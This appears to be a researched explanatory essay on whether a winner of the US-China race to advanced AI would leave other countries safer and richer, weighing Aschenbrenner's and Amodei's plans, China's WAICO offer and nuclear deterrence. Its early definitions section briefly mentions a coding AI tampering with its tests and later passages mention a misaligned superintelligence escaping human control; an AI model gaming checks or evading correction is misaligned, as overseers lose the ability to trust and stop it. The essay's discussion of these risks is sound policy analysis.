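# Whether Winning a Race to Advanced AI Secures Good Outcomes for Non-Winners

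## Who is racing, and who are the non-winners?

The AI race is a competition among companies and states to be first to build very capable artificial intelligence, or to gain the most from it. Some governments, company leaders and writers argue that the right winner, usually the United States or a coalition of democracies, would leave the rest of the world safer and richer. Critics reply that a winner might lose control of its AI, misuse it, or keep the gains at home. Both sides use "winner" to mean the first state, coalition or company to build superintelligence or gain a decisive lead in AI. A non-winner is anyone who does not control the winning AI, which is almost everyone, including most people in the winning country.

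### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A single system that could draft a contract, repair a payroll program, plan a laboratory experiment and do most other office work to a professional standard would qualify. Authors set the bar at different levels. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets it at the level of the most competent humans and notes that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. People arguing about who will "get to AGI first" may therefore have different events in mind.

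Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap could be as large as that between humans and frogs. An example would be a system that did decades' worth of the world's medical research in a few weeks.

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. Suppose a model finds a cheaper way to train models. Its developer uses the savings to train a better model, which finds further improvements faster. The loop can also run through hardware, if AI helps to design better chips or build more of them. This matters greatly in a race because it changes how much a small lead is worth. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without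 an agreed slowdown. At that tenfold pace, a rival six months behind would be behind by what used to be five years of progress. Sceptics answer that ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which AI may not speed up nearly as much.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. It is hard partly because developers reward measurable stand-ins for what they want. For example, a coding system rewarded when its programs pass tests may learn to tamper with the tests. The worst case is loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system.

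The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. A state would have this advantage if its AI could disable every rival's nuclear weapons and computer networks at little risk to the state. Being much stronger than rivals is not enough. Mateusz, writing in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted.

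### The race in December 2026

American companies lead the race. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the largest frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Their main foreign competitors are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, several of which release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

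Most recent estimates put the Chinese companies six to nine months behind. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the gap at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed (2026) also gave nine months as the upper end in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and named American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) among the causes.

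A lead measured in months depends on which models and tasks one compares, and it doesn't account for price. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it claimed the model performed comparably to the best American models. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called K3 likely the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model anywhere. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a batch of Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the American frontier at about a tenth of the price.

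The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the buildings could use, and then considered which Huawei chips would have filled them. They estimated its computing capacity as equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, or about an eighth at the top of the range.

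The gap between two sites can differ from the gap between their countries. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Wang puts the total American advantage in computing capacity at roughly seven to one. The advantage in chip production is larger. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would still leave it far behind Colossus 2.

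Chinese companies are only months behind despite having much less computing power, partly because following takes fewer resources than leading. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, one of a dozen experts interviewed for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), says the Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work. Following may become harder if AI begins to do most AI research. The number of AI systems a company could use for research would then depend on how many chips it can run, and the seven-to-one gap in computing power would matter more than the six-month lag.

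### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

American politicians often talk as if the US and China were racing to build advanced AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, thinks the premise is largely false. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He adds, in another passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that many of the story's promoters stand to profit from it through investments and looser regulation.

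Chinese policy documents provide the best support for this view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths" for general AI. The government also has not moved to pool the country's computing power, which a serious national project would need. The same article reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project"; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials who want to spread AI through every level of the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running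 multiple AI races* attributes the developers' different priorities both to this focus on adoption and to constraints on the industry.

Much of the sceptical case comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh and a small circle of co-authors, so the several articles that repeat it are not independent findings. Some of it is also dated. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI", but by September 2026 Thompson found this less certain. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI, and Chinese researchers were publishing more papers on AI that could direct its own improvement. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*, likewise reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap on self-improving AI.

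The newest evidence is mixed. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and judges that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI in an intelligence explosion could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. Days later Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. A party journal does not usually publish such a warning about something the leadership is racing to develop, but the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

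On balance, several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, but the Chinese state has not publicly adopted superintelligence as a goal. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view, but only about what China says and does in public. A secret programme is possible, but one on the scale of Colossus 2 would be hard to hide from the kind of satellite survey used to measure Horinger. The race to AGI that plainly exists is among American companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe.

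### What "winning" can mean

"Winning" can mean at least three things: being first to develop a capability, being first to put it to wide use, or gaining lasting dominance. A country can achieve any one of these without the others.

The estimates of six to nine months concern capability, and history gives little reason to think that being first in capability settles much. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an older Astral Codex Ten essay, uses electricity, cars and computers as examples. Some inventors and founders grew rich, but the balance of power hardly moved, and every developed country now has all three. The essay treats nuclear weapons as the great exception, because a state either has them or does not, but even there America's rivals soon caught up.

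Some Trump administration officials have used "winning" to mean that a country's AI is widely used. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Someone can hold this view and still think AGI is far off. Under this definition, China could also win while trailing at the frontier, by getting cheap and adequate models into more factories, phones and foreign ministries.

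The claim that the winner would dominate is a large one, because it requires a decisive strategic advantage that the winner can keep. Whether any lead would become such an advantage is a separate dispute. Mateusz distinguishes several propositions that advocates of racing tend to conflate, including that such an advantage is possible, that the United States could get it soon, and that it would be good if the United States had it. A country could build the best AI, gain a much stronger bargaining position, and still have to compromise with everyone else.

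The case for racing looks stronger than it is when people switch between these meanings. Astral Codex Ten criticizes people who dismiss alignment because they see AI as just another technology, but then refuse any delay because losing would be a disaster. Second place is tolerable if AI resembles electricity, but if AI could give one party control of the world, whether the winner can control the AI becomes the most urgent problem. The essay concedes that even a modest lead could tip a badly timed war, though such a lead would fall well short of settling the world's future.

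### The non-winners

If the United States or China wins, the other is the rival great power. Of the non-winners, it has the most to fear from a decisive advantage and the most ability to resist one, since both countries have nuclear weapons and strong AI companies.

The winner's allies are also non-winners, though they are better placed to benefit than the others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed an "entente" of democracies that would build AI quickly together and restrict their rivals' access to chips. But the partners would depend on systems owned by companies in one member country, and being allies would not guarantee them access. The Biden administration wrote a rule that, according to The Wire China, limited access to American technology by nations worldwide.

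Middle powers are states with real influence but no company at the frontier of AI. Many are also allies of a leading country, as Britain is of the United States, while others, such as Brazil, belong to neither camp. A few have something the leaders need. Taiwan, for example, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives it leverage but also makes it a likely place for a war to start.

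Poor countries mostly lack such leverage, so price and access matter most to them. The current race has helped with both. Asia Society notes that small models from Alibaba's Qwen family can run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the best models did a year earlier. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing later decides, but it can't be sure of getting the next one.

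Finally, the non-winners include citizens of the winning country who do not control its AI. "America wins" could mean that only a few officials and company owners win. Mateusz warns of power passing to a small "ruling class", and Rendall and colleagues warn of an American monopoly that empowers dictators at home. Unlike foreigners, these citizens can vote, but companies already use the race to weaken voters' influence. According to Transformer, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". If a company won instead of a state, its own government could also be a non-winner.

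### Four tests of a good outcome

"Safer and richer" is too loose to check against such different groups. Four questions make it more exact:

- Safety from catastrophe: does the group escape a major war, loss of control over AI, and other disasters on that scale?
- Freedom from coercion: can it refuse the winner's demands without facing attack, subversion or the loss of something it cannot do without?
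- A share of the gains: do its people actually receive better medicine, higher incomes or useful AI, and can they count on keeping them?
- A say in decisions: does it have real influence over how fast AI advances, which risks are acceptable and what the winner may do with its power?

The same outcome can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. Amodei would have a coalition offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition’s strategy to promote democracy", and keep a superior military in reserve for governments that decline. A country that accepted might get a good share of the gains but have little freedom from coercion. Astral Codex Ten supposes that a technological singularity would create so much wealth that almost any ruler, including Xi or Mark Zuckerberg, would let everyone enjoy it. Even if that were right, people's prosperity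 would depend on the ruler's permission.

Safety from catastrophe differs from the other three because the winner can lose it too. If a misaligned superintelligence escaped control, Americans and Chinese, rich and poor, would all suffer the result. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. Most of the people exposed to that risk would be non-winners who had not been consulted.

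## Why do some argue that the right winner would benefit everyone?

According to Mateusz, two essays from 2024 did the most to spread the idea that the United States should race to superintelligence: *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei. Both writers expect the leader in AI to become far stronger than everyone else and want it to offer the losers something. They disagree about when the leader should make the offer and what a country would have to do to accept it.

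### Aschenbrenner's plan: win first, then make a deal

Aschenbrenner's argument has roughly these premises:

1. Whoever has superintelligence will be able to defeat whoever lacks it.
2. China can compete once its leaders take AGI seriously, because it can build power plants and data centres faster than the US and can steal American algorithms.
3. A dictator with superintelligence could conquer other countries and make his rule at home permanent.
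4. Building superintelligence safely may require slowing down at the most dangerous moment, and only a developer with a comfortable lead can afford to do that.
5. Rivals who are running level will not keep a treaty to slow down.

He concludes that the main and perhaps only hope is for an American-led alliance of democracies to get well ahead and then enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. If he is right, non-winners need this outcome as much as Americans do, because a war or an uncontrolled AI would kill them too.

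Aschenbrenner supports the military claim with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. In a 100-hour ground war, American-led forces destroyed the Iraqi army, then the fourth largest in the world, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, because billions of AI researchers would be inventing weapons day and night. He also expects the leader to be able to find and disable an enemy's nuclear forces before they could fire.

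Past dictators depended on soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or turn on them. Aschenbrenner fears that an army of obedient robots would remove that check, and that AI could examine every citizen for signs of disloyalty. He says he favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and free societies can experiment and correct their mistakes. A Brazilian or a Kenyan could accept this reasoning without any loyalty to the United States. But it also counts somewhat against his remedy, an alliance strong enough to set rules for the whole world, because few outsiders would be able to correct the alliance's mistakes.

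The safety claim depends on the length of the lead. Aschenbrenner suggests that developers might have to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or give a large part of their computing power to alignment. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead this way and still come first. He thinks a country only two months ahead would keep racing, and that any victory would probably be pyrrhic.

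Most estimates put the American lead in December 2026 at six to nine months, which falls between his two cases. A six-month pause would use up most or all of it, so by his own standard the US does not have the healthy lead his argument for safety depends on. Aschenbrenner could reply that the lead will lengthen once AI does the research, since the US has far more chips to run it on. That may be true, but nobody has seen it happen yet, and a government would have to decide whether to pause before knowing if it would.

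Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty to slow AI development "fanciful" because each side would expect the other to cheat. When the US and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so a cheat who secretly built more would have gained little. If a few months' head start in AI is decisive, however, a cheat could gain everything. In his plan, the deal comes after a clear American win, because China would then have no prospect of catching up and the US would be strong enough to enforce the rules. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September to start talks on the subject, although neither had won. Talks are much easier to agree on than limits, so this is only weak evidence against him.

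Aschenbrenner's essay describes the deal in one short paragraph. The US would promise not to interfere in the affairs of China and other adversaries, and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. Aschenbrenner compares this with the nuclear bargain, in which the US offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that did not have nuclear weapons. He wants the US to make the offer partly to stop a desperate country that is losing the race from attacking or sabotaging American projects.

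Countries outside the contest would gain mainly in safety. Aschenbrenner worries that North Korea, for example, could use millions of AI scientists to develop biological weapons, and an American-enforced ban might prevent that. Such a ban would protect people in other countries as well as Americans. But the US would write the rules, and the losers would negotiate when they had the least to bargain with. "Peaceful benefits" could mean anything from a few new medicines to full access to the AI that discovers them.

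### Amodei's plan: a coalition that grows

Amodei would start making offers much earlier. In the passage that Mateusz quotes in full, the entente he proposed in 2024 needs only a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", to begin trading AI's benefits for support. As more countries joined, the entente's worst adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the same terms as everyone else. Under those terms, Amodei writes, they would give up competing with democracies in order to "receive all the benefits and not fight a superior foe".

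Two years later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* made the entente more like an organisation. He expects AI soon to resemble "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thinks a state three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He therefore argues that democracies should form a coalition and keep making it more attractive to join and less attractive to stay outside.

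Members would share chips and chipmaking machines and work together to deny both to adversaries. They would defend one another with AI-driven drones, cyberdefences and intelligence. They would also coordinate safety rules, which Amodei thinks should include compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones. He relies on trade and regulation to spread the economic gains. For instance, if members harmonised their approval of medicines, a drug discovered with AI could reach patients in every member country sooner. He adds that coordination "could help" bring benefits to developing countries, but is much less specific about this than about chips.

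To join, a government would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it, such as limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but these conditions would substantially limit how a state polices its people. For many people in autocracies, that would be the best part of the plan, since they might value protection from mass surveillance more than cheaper medicine.

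The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit others as they met its standards. Amodei writes that ideally the whole world would join. If it doesn't, he wants the members to be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay repressive. The plan therefore offers only a hope of eventually benefiting everyone, and until then it would leave some countries worse off. A poor country whose government could not or would not meet the standards would lose access to chips it might otherwise have bought.

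Amodei runs a company that would supply the coalition, and he benefits when Chinese competitors cannot get chips. Yet in the same essay he warns that neither governments nor companies can safely be given full control of such powerful AI. He has also become less keen on speed. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that in September he called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed.

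### What American officials claim

The official American case for winning the race is mostly about America. In 2024, the US-China Commission made an AGI Manhattan Project the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems that match or surpass humans in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whose criticism Mateusz summarises, pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

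The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, describes a race for "global dominance" and says winning will bring human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security "for the American people". Asia Times quotes another part of the opening, which predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". That passage includes allied countries, naming the winners as "the United States and its allies". In the White House announcement, David Sacks said the reason to win was to remain "the leading economic and military power".

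Foreigners appear in the plan as customers. According to the law firm Katten, the plan's main policies include having the Commerce and State Departments work with industry to export American AI. Customers can gain a great deal. A hospital in Manila that buys a good diagnostic system is better off, whatever the seller's motives. But the hospital gets only what it can pay for, and the seller hasn't promised to keep selling to it next year.

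President Trump has repeated that whoever wins AI wins, but he has said little about who else would gain. In July, he said the winner of the race was "probably going to win, period", according to IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026).

Trump's remarks in September come closer to claiming that winning would benefit everyone. Superville and Tang report that he argued winning would help address the risks of AI, which is a short version of Aschenbrenner's safety argument. But Aschenbrenner's argument works only if the leader uses some of its lead to work on safety, and Trump blamed the warnings about AI on "negative forces" that were bringing up "things that won't happen". A president who believes that has little reason to give up any of the lead. He did allow for some guardrails, and by November he was announcing joint ones with Xi Jinping, so his view may have shifted.

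Winning could make Americans safer and richer while most other people gained nothing. Anyone who argues that it would benefit everyone therefore has to explain how the gains would reach the rest of the world, for example through exports, military protection or safety work that covers all countries. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both try to explain this, but American officials mostly have not.

### China's offer

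China's leaders argue that nobody should win alone. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) called AI an asset that "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom" and said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He argued, roughly, that if a few countries keep AI to themselves, the divide between rich and poor countries will widen into a new "historical injustice". He therefore wants governments to encourage open-source AI, help poorer countries build up their skills, and make the rules together through the United Nations. He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", which looks like a reference to American export controls.

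This case has an advantage over the American ones because part of the benefit has already arrived. People can use Chinese open-source models now, without waiting for a winner to emerge and honour a deal. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) puts total downloads of these models at more than 10 billion, though Xinhua is a state news agency and downloads are not the same as users.

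At the conference, Xi announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Its founding agreement commits it to "shared benefits", according to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed, and eight more soon joined. The fullest account is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European office that follows technical standards in China. Any state may join. A council of members will make the decisions, and the organisation will concentrate on training, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. Its members include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa, Russia, Iran and Belarus, but no G7 country.

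António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended and gave the project some support, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A seat has some value for countries that would not be consulted under any American plan, but how much depends on how the council works in practice. SESEC found that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

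China's concrete pledges are modest compared with its language. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, or 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. He also promised AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Better storm warnings can save many lives, but none of these pledges addresses whether developing countries would have a share in a Chinese superintelligence.

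The offer also serves China's interests. Max Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, a commentary for the Stimson Center, argues that open Chinese models help shape technical standards and reduce other countries' reliance on American technology. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards, since most members have little AI capability of their own. American export policy is also meant both to benefit other countries and to serve American interests.

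The various offers differ most in what they ask for in return:

| Offer | What non-winners would get | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's deal | Non-interference and peaceful benefits for China and other adversaries; fewer superweapons in the world | Accept American-enforced safety rules and limits on the technology |
| Amodei's coalition | Chips, joint defence and faster access to AI's benefits for members | Meet safety standards, reject AI-powered repression and help to deny chips to adversaries |
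| AI Action Plan | American AI products | Buy them |
| WAICO | Training, technical cooperation and a seat on the council | Sign the founding agreement |

China asks the least of other governments. Because WAICO says it respects national sovereignty, a ruler could accept its training and models without promising anything about surveillance at home. That makes the offer attractive to governments, including some democratic ones that dislike being lectured, though it may appeal less to the people they govern. Amodei's coalition would do more for dissidents, but only in countries that joined.

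### Better than the other winner

Much of the support for racing doesn't depend on any of these offers. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety that considers superintelligence inevitable and concludes that its own side should be the one to build it. On this view, the United States only has to be a better winner than the likely alternative, even if it isn't generous, wise or especially trustworthy.

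Aschenbrenner makes this argument about China, citing the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, mass surveillance and the threat to Taiwan. He admits that the Communist Party might use superintelligence responsibly and leave other countries alone, but he doesn't want to rely on that. Many non-winners would agree. Someone in Taipei, for example, could think very poorly of American foreign policy and still firmly prefer an American win.

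The comparison is harder to dismiss than a promise of universal prosperity, because almost no criticism of the United States would refute it. But it has two limits.

People outside the two racing countries may see a smaller difference between the possible winners than Americans do, and so have less reason to accept danger to help the better one win. Suppose a hypothetical Taiwanese voter scores a future led by democracies at 80, one led by a dictatorship at 40, and a catastrophe at 0. Without an all-out race, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and if the world avoids it, the democracies have a 60% chance of winning. The expected score is 0.9 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40), or 57.6. If racing raises the democracies' chance to 80%, the expected score becomes (1 − c) × 72, where c is the new chance of catastrophe. Racing is worthwhile for this voter as long as c is below 20%.

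Now suppose a voter in a country that has had bad dealings with both powers gives the two futures 60 and 50. The score is 50.4 without a race and (1 − c) × 58 with one, so this voter should stop supporting the race once c passes about 13%. The first voter would accept up to ten extra percentage points of risk to get the better winner, and the second only about three. Neither is mistaken, because they have different amounts at stake in who wins. An American president deciding how fast to go would be choosing for both.

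The comparison is also limited because it assumes somebody must win. Much of China's public policy suggests that the state is not racing to superintelligence. If so, the alternative to an American victory might be a slower and more even spread of AI. An American race to superintelligence could also provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to beat, a danger Mateusz raises about the commission's Manhattan Project. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, proposes instead that both countries slow down together. Superville and Tang quote him as saying that "it should be easy to cooperate" on this. "Easy" seems much too hopeful, given how much each side could gain by cheating. Still, the comparison should include this option, because leaving it out makes racing look better than it otherwise would.

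Even some supporters of the race don't treat superintelligence as inevitable. When the AI companies' leaders asked for regulation in September, Sacks answered that they could simply agree not to build it. He may have meant this as a taunt, and an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. But if developers can choose to stop, supporters of the race can't take for granted that someone will build superintelligence.

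Being better than the Chinese Communist Party is also a low bar. A winner could clear it and still coerce its neighbours, keep most of the income from AI and ignore everyone else's views about risk. Tegmark, who opposes the entente, says that some of its supporters have private names for it, such as "hegemony" and "crush China", which fit a plan to beat a rival better than a plan to benefit the world.

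### Four claims inside the case for racing

Mateusz separates the case for racing into four theses, using Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage:

- **Theoretical:** it is possible to develop AI that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage.
- **Beneficial US hegemony:** other things being equal, it would be good for the US to be the first to gain that advantage.
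- **Practical:** the US can gain it in present conditions, and soon enough to justify the huge investment.
- **Race optimality:** trying to gain it is the best way for the US to make its values dominate the future, even if rivals or allies react with hostility.

Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. They might think such an advantage is possible but decades away, or that the US could gain it soon but would abuse it. They could also accept the first three claims and still oppose racing because they expect China's reaction to leave everyone worse off.

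Mateusz complains that people usually debate whether to race and assume the other three theses. This is a fair description of Trump's slogans but less fair to Aschenbrenner, who argues at length that superintelligence would be decisive and could come soon. Mateusz also says that most advocates don't explain what the US would do with its lead, and names Amodei as the one exception. Aschenbrenner is another, because he proposes a deal, though he gives it only a paragraph.

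The complaint is strongest against the thesis of beneficial hegemony. Mateusz notes that its supporters usually don't specify whom the hegemony would be good for. When pressed, they tend to say it would be good for American, Western or democratic values, or for humans in general. These answers are very different, because American values could dominate the world without an Indonesian farmer gaining any income, security or influence.

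The argument that an American victory would benefit everyone rests mostly on a comparison with China, which at best shows that an American victory would be less bad than a Chinese one. For people in other countries to gain, the US would also have to share its AI, and keep sharing it, when nothing forced it to. Aschenbrenner's practical reason for offering to share is that desperate rivals might otherwise attack or sabotage American projects. If superintelligence gives the US the complete dominance he expects, that reason will disappear soon after it wins.

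## Would the winner gain lasting dominance, and would that keep the peace?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect the leader in AI to become so strong that other countries will have good reason to accept its terms. For that, the leader would have to turn better software into power over countries that have armies, allies and in some cases nuclear weapons. It would then have to stay ahead, and those countries would have to let it reach that position without a war.

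### From a lead in AI to military power

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes four ways in which a lead in AI could become military dominance:

- Weapons research: AI scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. An army that began with horses and rifles would have modern tanks within a couple of years and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that.
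- Hacking: AI could cripple much of an enemy's military through its computers.
- Industry: robots could build factories that make more robots. The leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year and turn out missile interceptors by the million and drones by the billion.
- Disarming nuclear rivals: better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and interceptors could shoot down whatever the enemy still managed to launch.

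Some routes to dominance would work much faster than others. Hacking needs little more than the AI itself, so it could help the winner within weeks. Robot factories need land, metal and electricity, and might take years to outproduce a rival. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough for dominance in a fast intelligence explosion, and most of his examples are quick, such as shutting down enemy forces by hacking or using small swarms of drones to threaten every opposing leader.

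James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that even brilliant ideas would reach the battlefield so quickly. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays published with the research organisation RAND, he points out that somebody has to build factories for a new weapon and an army then has to learn to use it. Both involve thousands of small decisions that people and departments disagree about. If he is right, the country with the best-run arms industry may gain the most, even if it doesn't have the best AI.

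Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Attackers usually want three to five times as many troops as entrenched defenders have, but the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. It lost 292 dead, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000.

If military technology advanced at ten times the normal pace, a country would need to be two to three years ahead in AI to gain the 20-to-30-year lead that he credits for the coalition's 1991 victory. Today's lead is six to nine months, and AI would have to speed up military technology about fortyfold to turn six months into 20 years. Even then, the leader would have only the designs, whereas the coalition already had the weapons and trained crews.

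The bigger problem with the comparison is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could destroy its army without risking a nuclear strike on Washington or London. Even so, the coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would be decisive only if it met two conditions. It would have to improve military power very suddenly, because rivals could otherwise keep up or interfere, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. They write that the US might well win an all-out war with China today but won't risk losing a major city to do so.

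Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to retaliate after an enemy has attacked its nuclear forces, known as a "second strike". Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection nuclear deterrence gives. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, yet nobody dares invade it. The US has thousands more nuclear warheads but has been unable to make the Kim family give up theirs. Fearon compares wars between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

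To escape this, the leader in AI would need either to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or to stop nearly all of its missiles. That is a demanding standard. Suppose a rival has 60 launchers with one missile each, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would destroy all 60 only about 55% of the time. Adding a missile defence that stops nine in ten of the surviving missiles would cut the risk of at least one getting through, and so of losing a city, from 45% to about 6%.

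The president also couldn't be sure that the 6% was right. Fearon stresses that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against a real opponent, so even a very capable AI would have to rely on models full of assumptions. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher Fearon cites, argues that combining the data from all the sensors may be impossible for any computer.

The rival would also take countermeasures, many of which need no advanced AI. Fearon suggests separating nuclear command systems more strictly from outside networks, using decoys, and building missiles that change course at random. Submarines could hide in large lakes, out of reach of enemy navies. A desperate government could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the leader's territory in advance. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

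The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) makes the best case against Fearon's optimism, because it doesn't depend on miraculous AI. It suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leader could then build sensors, missiles and interceptors faster than a rival could build countermeasures. The rival could add decoys cheaply, but new submarines take many years to build. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces as now deployed, and that how quickly countries respond will depend on politics.

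Some people think this discussion underestimates superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues write that humans guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon argues persuasively that if superintelligence can do anything physics allows, racing to build it makes little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. He concludes that the rational response would be to stop all such work everywhere, by force if necessary.

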